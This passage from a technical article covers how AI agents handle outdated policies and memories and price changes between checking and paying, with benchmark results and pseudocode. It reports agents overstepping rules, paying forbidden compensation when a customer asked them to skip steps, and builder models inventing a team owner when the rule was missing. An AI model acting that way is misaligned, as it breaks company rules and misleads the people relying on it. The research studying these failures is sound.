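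Some updates failed because the builder missed files or ran unrealistic tests. When the software company's policies were first updated, Claude Sonnet 5.5 selected documents by modification date and missed newly added ones, and its agent's pass rate fell sharply. At a later stage, the benchmark limited how much text an agent could send to its model at once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3 had tested their agents without the limit, and the agents failed when prompts exceeded it. Sonnet had tested its agent under the limit, and the agent solved nearly every ticket in that stage. The tests in the fifth step of the procedure should therefore run under the same conditions as the live agent.

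Up-to-date documents did not make these agents reliable. An airline agent that had every rule a ticket required still failed about four times in ten. In one ticket, a customer asked for compensation for a flight cancelled with five days' notice, and politely asked the agent to skip the usual steps. The rule allowed compensation only when the airline gave less than 72 hours' notice, but agents whose files contained this rule still paid in 23 of 31 attempts.

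### Missing rules and leftover rules

In the benchmark, a missing rule usually did more harm than a leftover one, which suggests that companies should be careful about deleting documents just because they look old. On one airline support ticket about a hotel refund, agents that had three or four old versions of the rules passed all 14 attempts.

One example is a ticket that recurred at all six stages. A passenger's flight landed more than four hours late and the special meal was missing, so the airline at first owed $150 in compensation and a $50 goodwill credit. The compensation rose to $175 on 15 August, and the goodwill credit to $60 on 1 November. One agent built by Claude Opus 5.5, which used notes and a search index, paid the right amounts at every stage, even though its notes contained four superseded rule versions by the last one.

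Another Opus 5.5 agent used raw documents with an index and passed only once. The judging model found fewer than half of the ticket's rules in the agent's files. At one stage this agent searched for the August change by name, then paid $200 because of an outdated draft. In 288 attempts across this ticket and a similar one, no agent paid the old $150 after the increase. The agents could apparently reject an old figure when they also had the new one.

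But among airline tickets for which the agent held every required rule, the pass rate fell from about seven in ten to roughly one in three once six or more old versions had accumulated. This is a correlation. An agent with so many leftovers may have had notes that were disorganised in other ways, and a rule that has changed often may be harder to apply. Still, the result supports removing old versions regularly, after somebody has checked that the replacement covers everything the old rule did. In the shoe shop, for instance, the old article might be the only page that covers who pays for return postage.

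The software company assigns requests for audit-log exports to different teams depending on how the customer uses its service. In the altered documents, the researchers deleted the clause that named the teams, so the agent should have left the team field alone or handed the ticket to a person. Instead, agents sent 57 of 70 requests to a team called Eng Platform and passed only 8. Across all the tickets, deleting clauses lowered builders' scores by a median of 15 points, far more than splitting rules across several pages did.

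In their main analysis, Devanathan and colleagues say the agents took the team's name from a note marked as no longer applicable. In an appendix, they trace the choice to an emergency contact on the company's escalation page. Either way, the builders filled the gap with a name from a document that didn't answer the question. All seven wrote an owner into their agents' instructions, even though the export procedure listed ownership as "pending platform ownership update". The few agents that passed had only put off filling in the field and showed no sign of recognising the gap.

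When a company withdraws a rule without replacing it, the record should say that no rule applies and that a person must decide. Because the builders ignored a similar notice, the company's software should also block the action. For example, a returns agent with no current refund window should be unable to issue a refund.

The benchmark has several limits. The researchers ran each combination of builder, setting and design only once, so small differences between designs could be due to chance. A different runtime model might handle old versions better or worse, or make better use of a search index. The customers were simulated, and each ticket had only one pattern of customer behaviour. The judging model could establish that an old rule was in an agent's files, but not that it caused a particular mistake. In the document set with deliberate contradictions, every outdated page carried a date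 or a label such as "draft". The contradictions did little harm there, but pages in a real company often have no such label, and the shoe shop's help-centre article had none.

### What happens when a model keeps rewriting a policy

Even if compiled notes work well, letting a model tidy and improve a company's policies automatically can ruin them, as Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*. They gave a model a document and a one-sentence description of its topic, then asked it to identify problems and improve the text. They repeated this on each new version for 30 rounds, without telling the model whether an agent using the document did better or worse.

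Most of the documents were "skills", expert instructions for tasks such as data analysis. In an additional experiment, published with the others in November 2026, the researchers used the airline and retail policies from τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark. Two models rewrote the policies, and each then served as the agent on 164 tasks.

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate with the original policies | 64.0% | 72.6% |
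| Pass rate after 30 rewrites | 25.6% | 18.9% |
| After restoring lost details that the model had never written itself | 48.2% | 37.8% |
| After restoring the other lost details | 23.2% | 19.5% |

To find out what had been lost, the researchers asked each model to write ten policies from the topic alone. They then split the original policies into small items, such as paragraphs or list entries, and had a model judge which items appeared in the ten versions. This separated items the model would write for any airline or shop, which appeared in all ten, from items specific to this company, which appeared in none.

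The rewrites lost unusual items more often than common ones. GPT-5.6 Luna kept 45% of the items that appeared in none of its own versions and 73% of those that appeared in all ten. GPT-6.1 Sol kept 66% and 87%. This is because a model rewriting without feedback can draw only on the text in front of it and its own idea of what such a text should contain. It may therefore rewrite a common rule that it dropped in an earlier round, but it has no way to recover an unusual one. In the experiments with skills, only 6% of the unusual items lost in the first rewrite were present after the thirtieth, compared with 30% of the other lost items.

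A model often has no basis for predicting the rules that distinguish one company from another. It might well predict that a returns policy allows 30 days and requires the original packaging, but not that purchases from 1 April have 14 days or that there is an exception for made-to-measure boots. It could replace either of these rules with something more usual. The risk is especially high for a recently changed rule, because the model may have learned the old version in training.

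Restoring the unusual items recovered about 59% of the lost performance for GPT-5.6 Luna but only 35% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Sol had kept more of these items than Luna, yet its performance fell further. The number of lost items is therefore a poor measure of the damage, since one missing exception can affect many requests. The restored policies still contained text the models had added, which may account for some of the remaining loss.

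Few companies would rewrite a policy 30 times without testing it, and these rewrites applied no actual policy change. The airline and retail results also come from only two models and two policies. But for skills, the first rewrite alone lowered the average pass rate by 7.1 points, about half of the eventual 14.6-point loss.

Compiled notes are also a model's rewriting of company documents, yet they gave good results, probably because the builders in Context2Agent Bench had the current documents at every update and could recover a detail they had left out earlier. The models that Guo and colleagues tested saw only their own latest version. An automatic update should therefore always start from the authoritative source, never from the agent's previous summary of it.

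It should also change as little as possible. If only the refund window changes, the model should edit that record and leave the rest of the policy alone. A program can then compare the two versions and show the owner every number, date, condition or exception that differs. Guo and colleagues suggest leaving the unusual items untouched while a model rewrites everything else, though they haven't tested this. They did find that marking those items in the original skills and telling agents to follow them as written raised the average pass rate by 4.8 points without changing the experts' wording.

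Even a small edit needs checking. Prior and colleagues (2025), cited by Shah and colleagues, had language models apply amendments to statutes. Their output exactly matched the correct text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. Some mismatches may have been harmless differences in wording, but a company can't know that without comparing the texts.

### Clarifying ambiguous policies with PolicyBank

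A policy can be current and still not match what the company intends. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses an airline policy that promises a full refund to insured customers who cancel "given health or weather reasons". In the test, the airline is also supposed to accept other unforeseen reasons, so an agent that follows the wording refuses valid claims.

PolicyBank stores an entry for each kind of action, such as cancelling an insured booking. Each entry lists the conditions that must hold before the agent takes that action. While developers test the agent, they mark each attempt as right or wrong and explain what should have happened. A second model then adds an entry, revises one or leaves them unchanged. The model's first revision of the insurance rule was too broad and let a customer cancel by choice. After another failed test, the model limited the refund to cancellations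 for unforeseen reasons.

On 21 airline tasks built around such ambiguities, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 1% of attempts without PolicyBank and 74% with it. Clarifications written by people raised the figure to 90%. Success reached only 31% when the second model learned whether each attempt had passed but didn't receive the developers' explanations. The rewriting models lacked this feedback.

The "true" policies in this test came from cases where a benchmark's answers contradicted its written rules. In a real company, the written rule might be right and the tester wrong, so the policy's owner should approve each clarification. PolicyBank isn't designed to track dated changes. Its entries are extra copies of the policy, and each one needs a link to the clause it explains so the owner can find it when that clause changes.

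## Removing outdated facts from an agent's memory

An agent's own notes are harder to keep current than a company's policies because nobody is responsible for updating the notes. The agent writes them as it works, often from a single email, and may reuse them months later without anyone having read them.

Suppose a café's purchasing agent buys coffee beans from a wholesaler called Alder and pays each invoice automatically if the price matches its notes. Alder charges €18 a kilo in January, €21 from 1 March, €20 from 1 May and €18 again from 1 July. It announces each change by email, and the agent notes it. On 10 July the agent receives an invoice for beans delivered on 8 July and a late invoice for a delivery on 15 March. It should accept €18 a kilo for July and €21 for March.

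### How a note leads to a payment

In a typical memory system, the process has four steps:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads Alder's email and writes a short statement, such as "Alder charges €21 a kilo for beans".
2. **Store.** A smaller model converts the statement into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its meaning, and the software saves both.
3. **Retrieve.** When an invoice arrives, the software converts the question "What does Alder charge for beans?" in the same way and finds the notes with the closest embeddings.
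4. **Act.** The software adds those notes to the prompt, and the model compares them with the invoice and decides whether to call the payment tool.

All four notes match the question about equally well, so similarity search doesn't favour the current price, just as it doesn't favour the current version of a policy. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) measured how often this goes wrong, using 892 Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. On the 468 facts reserved for testing, similarity search ranked an outdated statement first for 53% of questions.

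The software could instead check for contradictions when it stores a new note, by looking for an old note that closely resembles it. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) shows that similarity alone can't reliably distinguish a contradiction from a repeat. Across 98 labelled pairs of statements, contradictions had an average similarity of 0.812 to the original, slightly higher than the 0.800 for repeats. Changing €18 to €21, for example, alters less of a sentence than rewording it does. As a test for repeats, similarity scored 0.59, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

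### Three designs for the same price

When a price changes, an agent's memory system can overwrite the old price with the new one, store every price with its dates and filter them when reading, or give the model all the notes and rely on it to identify the current price.

| | Replace when writing | Keep dates, filter when reading | Let the model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prices in memory on 10 July** | €18 | €18, €21, €20, €18 | €18, €21, €20, €18 |
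| **Price for 8 July** | €18 | €18 | €18 if the model picks the latest |
| **Price for 15 March** | €18, which is wrong | €21 | €21 if the notes have dates and the model uses them |
| **Price for 8 July if the May email arrives late, on 9 July** | €20, which is wrong | €18 | €18 if the model goes by start date, not order of arrival |

Replacement is the simplest design and works well when updates are clear and arrive in order. In a test of such updates, *TEPA* (2026) reports 89.0% accuracy for a memory that keeps only the last value written, against 58.3% for one that only adds notes. But replacement erases the old value, so after July the café's agent would have no record that the café ever owed Alder €21.

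Keeping the dates requires two short operations:

```
write(fact, value, start, source):
    add a row: fact, value, start, source, recorded = now
    sort the rows for this fact by start, then by recorded
    set each row's end to the start of the next row
    leave the last row's end blank

read(fact, date):
    find the row for this fact where start <= date
        and (end is blank or date < end)
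    if there is one, return its value and source
    otherwise, return "unknown"
```

The late May email does no harm, because the program sorts by start date. If Alder corrects a price without changing its start date, the program uses the correction. An auditor can also find out what the agent treated as current on 10 May by running the same steps on the rows recorded by that date.

If the program discards the July email as a repeat of the January one because both give €18, it will keep treating the May price of €20 as current indefinitely. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) reports this fault in a rule-based program that removed duplicate statements before sorting them by date. A program should therefore treat a statement as a repeat only if its start date also matches.

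### What happens when old values reach the model

Yadav's own system, MemStrata, works much like the pseudocode, but it closes the old row when a new value arrives instead of sorting rows by start date. A language model converts each statement into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Alder's beans", "cost per kilo" and "€21". If a stored row has the same subject and relation but a different object, ordinary code closes that row. Searches cover only the open rows.

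Yadav tested this on 90 scenarios about software. In each, the memory received two statements that differed in only one value, and no word such as "deprecated" showed which was older. A small model then answered a question about the current value. One baseline was ordinary similarity search, and another had a language model reorder the search results.

| What had changed | Correct: similarity search | Correct: with reordering | Correct: MemStrata | Old value given when forced to answer: similarity search | Old value given when forced to answer: MemStrata |
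|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function names and other code details | 43% | 47% | 100% | 40% | 3% |
| Configuration settings | 25% | 25% | 100% | 35% | 0% |
| Version numbers of components | 20% | 20% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Interfaces to other programs | 40% | 40% | 95% | 35% | 0% |

Much of the gap in correct answers came from the model refusing to answer. When it had to answer, similarity search was right 63% to 85% of the time. Similarity search did best on version numbers, probably because a higher number is usually newer. That shortcut would fail with Alder's prices. When Yadav stopped MemStrata from closing old rows and changed nothing else, its average fell from 99% to 33%, almost the same as similarity search's.

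On facts that hadn't changed, MemStrata did about as well as similarity search. It scored 82% on project facts, against 86% for similarity search, and both scored 30% on long dialogues. An earlier version that also merged similar notes to save space fell to 62% and 13%, so a memory should retire contradicted facts without merging the rest.

Yadav develops MemStrata and also wrote the scenarios, whose fixed wording suited the system. MemStrata matched about 97% of the code statements correctly, but only about 44% of those in a set written in freer prose. It answered 62% of the questions on that set correctly, compared with 74% for search with reordering.

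StaleBench distinguishes whether the current fact comes first in the search results from whether old versions also appear. Yadav's test combines the two. Murshed had two models answer questions such as "Which team does S currently play for?" from up to five retrieved statements.

| Memory design | Current fact ranked first | Qwen2.5 14B correct, no dates | Qwen2.5 14B correct, years shown | GLM-4.6 correct, no dates | GLM-4.6 correct, years shown |
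|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, rank by similarity | 46.4% | 55.8% | 95.9% | 61.1% | 95.7% |
| Keep everything, put the newer of the top two first | 92.5% | 32.9% | 95.7% | 67.7% | 94.4% |
| Keep everything, match by name, newest first | 98.9% | 32.7% | 98.3% | 68.4% | 95.7% |
| Match by name and overwrite old versions | 98.9% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 97.2% |

The last two designs returned the same statement first for each of the 468 questions. Without dates, the old versions further down the list lowered Qwen2.5's score by 65.6 percentage points and GLM-4.6's by 29.5 points. Showing the year beside each statement removed almost all of this loss, so letting the model judge which statement is current can work if the notes have reliable dates.

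Putting the newer of two results first is also riskier for facts that change often. This method ranked the current fact first for 96.7% of facts with two versions, but only 53.3% of those with three or more. If the memory holds four prices from Alder, the two closest matches might both be out of date.

A model may still choose the old value when the prompt explains which one is newer. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. When the current fact appeared with three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the old version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and 87.8% for Qwen3 14B. In all 50 errors, the models gave the old value.

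The updates in that test were invented, while the old values were often true in the real world, so the models' training may have favoured the old ones. Both models are small by current standards, and Qwen3's smaller drop suggests that the size of the drop depends on the model.

### Where fixed rules fail

Assigning the `fact` label in the pseudocode is the hardest part of the work. Before the program can compare two prices, something has to recognise that both emails concern the same beans from the same supplier. Whatever does this can miss the match, choose the wrong fact, or put the emails in the wrong order.

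**The program doesn't recognise the change.** Murshed replaced full names with short forms after the first mention, so that "Marcelo Ebrard" became "Ebrard". Overwriting facts by exact name match then ranked the current fact first for only 16.9% of questions, down from 97.2%. Adding a list of known short forms raised this to 77.6%, and also using the list to interpret the questions raised it to 91.2%. A company can build such a list from its supplier and product records.

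Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, studied superseded facts in personal assistants' memory, such as an old meeting time. They checked what the memory put in the prompt before the model answered. None of 1,200 prompts contained a superseded value when the labels were correct, compared with 70.3% without labels and 37.0% when they made the program miss 20% of matches.

Matching almost never worked outside such controlled data. Deng and Sinchaisri tested it on 32 questions from LongMemEval, a public test built from long conversations. Each question involved a message that updated an earlier one. They tried several ways of having models assign the labels, including showing the models the labels already in use. The best method gave both messages the same label in two of the 32 pairs.

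**The program attaches the change to the wrong fact.** If the café's agent files a new decaf price under ordinary beans, it closes the correct price for ordinary beans and leaves the outdated decaf price open. Deng and Sinchaisri compared a simple rule-based labeller with four language models on reworded messages. They counted a prompt as clean if it contained the current value and neither an old value nor one belonging to somebody else. The models recognised 98.0% to 99.6% of labels, compared with 80.7% for the rules, yet 78.1% of prompts were clean with the rules and 56.0% to 64.4% with the models.

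The rules missed 245 labels but never assigned a wrong one, while each model assigned between 13 and 93 messages to the wrong fact, for example by confusing a meeting with its room. A missed match leaves both the old and new values in the prompt, so the model may still choose correctly, but a wrong match can remove the correct value and leave no trace of it.

Letting a model edit old notes directly carries the same risk. Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a published method where a model reviews the five stored facts closest to each new statement. With GLM-4.6 as editor, 98.0% of final answers were right. With Qwen2.5 14B, the editor also deleted facts about people not mentioned in the new statement, and the search results contained no version of 13.3% of the facts.

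**The program puts changes in the wrong order.** When Deng and Sinchaisri delivered the updates for 30% of the facts out of order, the share of clean prompts fell by 13 points. Sorting by the time stated in the message restored it. When Murshed made the older version arrive last for a quarter of the facts, the score for exact-name overwriting fell from 97.2% to 72.9%. Overwriting only when the new statement had a later date kept the score at 97.2%, but it fell to 48.8% when the dates were scrambled. The café should therefore sort by the start dates in Alder's emails, but a company whose imported records all show the import date may do better with order of arrival.

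### When deleting does more harm than good

Whether automatic deletion is worthwhile depends on these errors. Vinayaka built ValidityMem-530, a set of 530 questions, each with 9 to 11 stored memories. The scenarios include values that change once, expire, or change and then return to an earlier value. One method removed memories labelled as outdated before the model answered, unless the question was about the past. Another gave the model every memory without labels.

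On a subset of 204 questions, deleting outdated facts using perfect labels raised accuracy by 18.6 points for GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 23.0 points for Claude Sonnet 5. After Vinayaka corrupted about half the labels, deletion lowered accuracy by about 18 points for all three. Deletion stopped helping once the share of correct labels fell to between 67% and 76%, depending on the model.

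The effect of deletion also depended on the kind of labelling error. In a test with Haiku, Vinayaka corrupted 40% of the relevant labels. Deletion still raised the score by 10.7 points when the errors left outdated facts in place, but lowered it by 3.3 points when they removed current ones. A rule-based labeller that was right 81% of the time improved answers by at most 2.6 points, even though random errors at that rate would have left a clear gain. This labeller treated values that returned after a change as repeats and discarded them. With perfect labels, deletion helped GPT-4o mini most in those cases, by 41 points.

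Keeping every memory and labelling the doubtful ones was also risky. The least accurate labels lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 11.8 points because they steered it towards the wrong memory. Vinayaka suggests testing deletion on a sample of the system's own questions and using it only if it improves the answers. On held-out questions, this approach scored 65.5%, compared with 64.1% for always deleting and 56.9% for never deleting. A company that can't run such a test should keep the agent's memories unlabelled.

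### Changes that nobody states

Some notes become outdated without any new value to replace them. Suppose the café's agent wrote in March, "Alder is too expensive for the house blend, so use Birch". The return to €18 undermines that note, but a program that compares prices wouldn't link the two, because the note contains no price.

*STALE* tests such implicit changes in 400 scenarios with three questions each. In one, a user says they cycle to work and later mentions having broken a leg. The first question is whether the user still commutes by bike. The second is a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", and the third is a request for a commute plan that mentions neither fact. In half of the scenarios, the new message concerns the same subject as the old one, such as a new lease in another city. In the other half, it concerns a different subject that affects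 the old fact, as the broken leg affects the commute.

| System | Direct question: same subject / knock-on | Question assuming the old fact: same subject / knock-on | Ordinary request: same subject / knock-on | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
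| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |

The direct question prompts the model to compare the two messages. An ordinary request doesn't, and a question that assumes the old fact points the model to the old message. In an analysis of what caused the errors, LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems tested, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact, but the answer was still wrong in 99% of those cases.

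LightMem's failures began when it stored the new message. Its search found the related old note in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those notes for an update. Both notes therefore stayed in memory with equal standing, and the old one usually ranked first when a question mentioned it.

When a new message arrives, CUPMEM, the researchers' prototype, searches for old notes that the message could affect, including notes on other subjects. A model then decides whether to keep, retire or replace each note, or mark it as unresolved. CUPMEM raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on ordinary requests, so retiring the old note doesn't guarantee that the agent will plan around the new one.

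Newer designs have beaten these scores. *TRACE* (2026) reports 90% to 91% with a Gemini model on two groups of 64 knock-on scenarios from the test.

### Agents that ignore the right value

*When Does Memory Help?* tests agents on the actions they take instead of the answers they give, in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In its hardest tasks, a user agrees on a value, such as a refund amount, in one session and revises it in another. The agent must then use the latest value in a later session. A program checks whether the agent changed the records correctly. Agents without memory almost never succeeded.

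When similarity search supplied the correct value, the agent ignored it 45% of the time. The true rate may be somewhat lower, because the program sometimes missed a value the agent used in a different format. The old amount often appeared beside the new one, and the agent averaged the two, asked the user or chose the old one.

Removing the old value helped more than improving the search. Across three models and the three kinds of work, agents succeeded in 30% to 95% of the hardest tasks with similarity search and 70% to 100% with a fact store that overwrote old values. Agents with a summary that a model rewrote after every session scored 80% to 100%, although Guo and colleagues' rewriting experiments suggest that summaries may lose unusual details over time. Adding similarity search to the fact store made results worse, because the search brought the old values back. Claude Sonnet 5 showed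 the same pattern in customer support, scoring 75% with similarity search and 100% with either the fact store or the summary.

The study also measures the harm from outdated notes:

stale-memory harm = success rate with clean memory − success rate with outdated notes added

When the researchers added outdated records at a rate of 30%, the combined memory lost 25 points in customer support. The fact store lost 20 points, though that drop could be due to chance. In the simplest customer support tasks, the fact store cost $0.00066 per session, less than the weaker designs of similarity search ($0.00073) and rereading every past conversation ($0.00126).

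Ignoring a value was not always a mistake. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in only 75% of the customer support tasks even with complete transcripts, because it sometimes quoted the revised refund and then asked for a supervisor's approval. It asked because the only evidence for the new amount was its own earlier messages repeating what the user had said. A shop might well want that caution before paying a refund, so a team that measures ignored values should read the transcripts before trying to eliminate such cases.

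### Deleting old facts or keeping them

Deleting old facts makes a memory smaller and keeps them out of the prompt. Closing the old rows and excluding them from ordinary searches also keeps them out of the prompt, and it preserves the evidence. When Murshed matched facts reliably, closing old rows gave the same accuracy as overwriting them, with 995 stored statements instead of 467. With the weaker similarity matching, closing rows scored 82.1% and overwriting 85.9%. Text is cheap to store, so for most companies, being able to reverse a wrong match is worth the extra rows.

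Marking a fact as outdated helps only if the agent's search takes the mark into account. Graphiti, a memory system that marks outdated facts as invalid, ranked the current fact first for only 34.7% of questions in Murshed's test because its default search ignored those marks. Putting valid facts first raised this to 83.3%. Another system, Mem0, updated old memories in release 0.1.118 but only added new ones in release 2.0.11. A team can check its own installation by storing two values for one fact and asking for the current one.

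The café needs its history to pay the March invoice, answer a dispute or explain a past payment to its accountant. It should keep dated rows for prices, contract terms and anything else that past transactions depend on. The agent can simply overwrite temporary details that nobody will ask about later, such as which page of a catalogue it has reached.

When two records conflict and the program can't tell which is current, it should keep both and stop the agent from acting until the conflict is resolved. *StateFuse* (2026) tested agents that could verify a conflict and found that those whose memory preserved it reached the right outcome every time. Agents whose memory had already reduced each conflict to one value succeeded in 60% of cases and acted confidently on a wrong value in the other 40%. An agent can check conflicting rows by following each row's link to its source, but the link doesn't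 prove that the row is current. Nakayashiki points out that a link still leads to the right document after a newer one has replaced it.

Personal information is the main exception to keeping history. If a customer asks the café to erase an old address, closing the row leaves the address in the agent's memory. The café must delete the address itself and every copy of it in summaries, logs and later notes. Deng and Sinchaisri warn that their own system doesn't fully delete such facts or the associations it has derived from them.

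## Confirming the price or rule at the moment of action

However well an organisation maintains its documents and its agent's memory, the agent still reads a price at one moment and pays at another. The engineering firm's agent, for example, might book its €240 flight like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent reads a fare of €240 |
| 10:04 | The traveller approves the booking |
| 10:05 | The airline raises the fare to €262 |
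| 10:06 | The agent pays |

Six minutes pass between the price check and the payment. The traveller's approval doesn't shorten that gap, because it was for the 10:00 price. If the airline charges the fare in force when the payment arrives, the firm pays €22 more than the traveller approved.

### Why a second look cannot close the gap

The agent could reread the fare at 10:05:58, two seconds before paying. It would see €262 and stop. But the airline might have changed the fare at 10:05:59 instead, too late for the agent to see. The agent reads the fare and pays in separate messages, and the airline's system can change the fare between answering the first and receiving the second.

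Checking the price again just before paying still greatly reduces the risk. If a fare changes every six hours on average, the chance of a change is about 1.7% within six minutes and about 0.009% (1 in 10,800) within two seconds. For a single flight, the remaining risk is hardly worth more engineering. It matters more when buyers compete. If two agents check the last seat at the same moment, both see it as available and try to pay, and only the airline's system can decide which gets it.

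The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only two studies of the gap between checking information and acting on it. For the benchmark TOCTOU-Bench, Lilienthal and Hong (*Mind the Gap*, 2025) took 66 banking, travel and office tasks from an existing test. They judged by hand that in 56 of them a later step relied on information read earlier, so the gap is common in tasks like these.

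In the tasks that used the workplace chat service Slack, an average of 1.70 seconds passed between the two tool calls. The researchers cut this gap to 0.07 seconds by combining the calls into one tool, so that the model (GPT-4o) no longer had to interpret the first result before making the second call. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans only reduced the number of plans with a gap from 55 to 53.

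With all the researchers' measures combined, the share of completed runs with a gap fell from 12% to 8%. The starting figure is oddly low, given that 55 of the 66 plans had a gap. Perhaps the researchers counted gaps with their automatic detector, which found only 14% of those in the agent's own plans. That would be about 8 of the 55, or 12% of all 66 plans. The timings are therefore more informative than this drop.

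The other study, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested ten open-source agents that operate websites through a browser. Its test set, DYN-WEB, consists of nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. In one case, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning. All ten agents failed this case and every other case involving changed prices, changed stock or expired codes. Three agents coped when only the layout changed, because they identified a button by its place in the page's code instead of its position on the screen.

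The researchers then tried two remedies on one of the agents. A warning in its instructions to watch for page changes made no difference. A program that monitored the page and cancelled the action if anything relevant had changed reduced the failures from all 14 cases to none, with ten runs of each. It added less than 0.05 seconds per step and shortened the gap from around 10 seconds of planning to about 0.13 seconds.

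Jiang and colleagues timed the changes on their own pages to fall within the gap, so the failure rates don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The monitoring program checks only the open page, so it can't detect a fare increase on the airline's server if that page doesn't refresh. It can also stop the agent unnecessarily over a harmless change, such as a new advertisement.

### Letting the seller's system enforce the condition

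To ensure that nothing changes between the check and the sale, the seller's system has to do the check as part of the sale. The agent sends its condition with the booking, and the system rejects the booking if the condition no longer holds.

HTTP, the standard that browsers and other programs use to communicate with web servers, has long had a way to check that a record hasn't changed before acting on it. A server can label each version of a record with a code called an ETag. The agent includes that code with its request, in a header named If-Match, and the server carries out the request only if the record still has the same code. Otherwise the server changes nothing and returns status 412, "Precondition Failed".

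The code has to cover the right information. If it covers the timetable but not the fare, the server won't detect a price rise. If it covers the seat map as well, any booking by another passenger will cause a refusal. Some servers ignore the header and carry out the request anyway. A developer can check for this by sending a request with a deliberately wrong code on a test account and seeing whether the server refuses it.

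A quote with an identifier and an expiry time can prevent the seller from refusing a purchase because the price has changed. For example, an airline promises €240 until 10:15, and the agent pays using the quote's identifier. But some identifiers only record which offer the buyer saw and don't guarantee its price. A hotel booking request in Expedia Group's *Lodging Booking API* contains an offer token from an earlier step, along with the price and currency, so the receiving system can compare the buyer's price with its own. Quotes expire by the seller's clock, so the agent should not wait until the last second to pay.

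The agent can also send a maximum price. This allows for small price changes but doesn't protect the other terms. An airline could remove the baggage allowance and still charge less than the maximum. A seller who knows the buyer's limit may be tempted to charge that much, so it is safer to give the limit only to the payment company when the seller doesn't need it.

A hold reserves the seat at a fixed price for a few minutes. This protects the traveller against a sell-out as well as a price rise, and gives them time to notice a wrong date. The seller risks losing a sale because nobody else can buy the seat in the meantime. Airlines would probably restrict or charge for holds if agents routinely held ten flights while comparing them.

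| Condition | Result at 10:06 if the fare is now €262 | Result if the fare is now €246 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Firm pays €262 | Firm pays €246 |
| Version number covering the fare | Airline refuses | Airline refuses |
| Binding quote until 10:15 | Firm pays €240 | Firm pays €240 |
| Maximum price of €250 | Airline refuses | Firm pays €246 |
| Seat held since 10:01 | Firm pays €240 | Firm pays €240 |

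The seller's system has to make the comparison and the booking in one step, or the fare could change between them. A database transaction does this. Either all of its changes take effect or none do, and a lock stops other programs from changing the fare in the meantime. But a transaction covers only the seller's own records, not a payment at the customer's bank, so sellers usually hold the goods, take the payment and then confirm the order.

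The same approach works for rules. The shoe shop's payment system could require every refund request to name the rule it relies on. If the agent cited RET-1, the record of the 30-day rule, when requesting a refund for the boots bought on 3 April, the system would look up the record and refuse, because the rule covers only purchases made up to 31 March. It would still accept RET-1 for sandals bought on 31 March.

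### The booking rewritten

In this version of the booking, a version number covers the baggage and cancellation terms, and a maximum covers the price. A small price rise therefore doesn't stop the booking, but the loss of the baggage allowance does. The agent runs these steps:

```
offer = read_offer(flight)         # 10:00, €240 guaranteed until 10:15
approval = ask_traveller(offer)    # 10:04, same terms, up to €250
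key = new_random_key()
save(key, offer, approval)         # before sending anything

reply = book(offer.id, offer.terms_version,
             approval.max_total, key)              # 10:06
if there is no reply:  send the same request again with the same key
if the reply is 412:   compare the current offer with the approval
```

The airline runs these:

```
book(offer_id, terms_version, max_total, key):
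    begin transaction
        if an order already exists for this key: return that order
        lock the flight's fare, terms and seats
        if no seat is left: return "sold out"
        if terms_version is not current: return 412 and the current offer
        total = quoted price if the quote is still valid,
                otherwise the current fare
        if total > max_total: return 412 and the current offer
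        hold one seat at this total
        save the order under this key as "held"
    commit

    charge the card for the total, using the same key
    if the payment succeeds: mark the order "booked"
    if the bank refuses:     release the seat, mark the order "failed"
    if there is no answer:   keep the hold and look up the payment by its key
    return the order
```

At 10:06 the firm pays €240, because the quote is still valid. At 10:16 the airline would compare the current fare of €262 with the €250 maximum and refuse.

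### Retrying without buying twice

Suppose the airline completes the booking but its reply gets lost. The agent can't tell this from a request that never arrived. If it starts again from the search page, it may buy another ticket. If it resends the same request with the same idempotency key, the airline finds the existing order and returns it.

The airline has to look for the key before it checks seat availability. Otherwise, if the agent bought the last seat and then retried, the airline would report "sold out" for a ticket the firm already owns. The agent should create a new key only after a definite refusal, or when somebody wants an additional ticket. Ordinary code should store the key before the first attempt, because a language model's context may no longer include that attempt.

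Businesses that use the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for shopping through agents, keep idempotency keys for at least 24 hours, according to Implexa. A key may be gone by the time an agent resumes a task two days later, so the agent should search for an existing order before sending anything.

Under UCP's *Checkout Capability* specification, once a business has accepted a request to complete a purchase, the agent's platform may not start another request and should look up the status of the checkout instead. The platform also may not treat the purchase as cancelled until the business confirms the cancellation, because a cancellation can arrive just as the order goes through.

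### What the commerce protocols require

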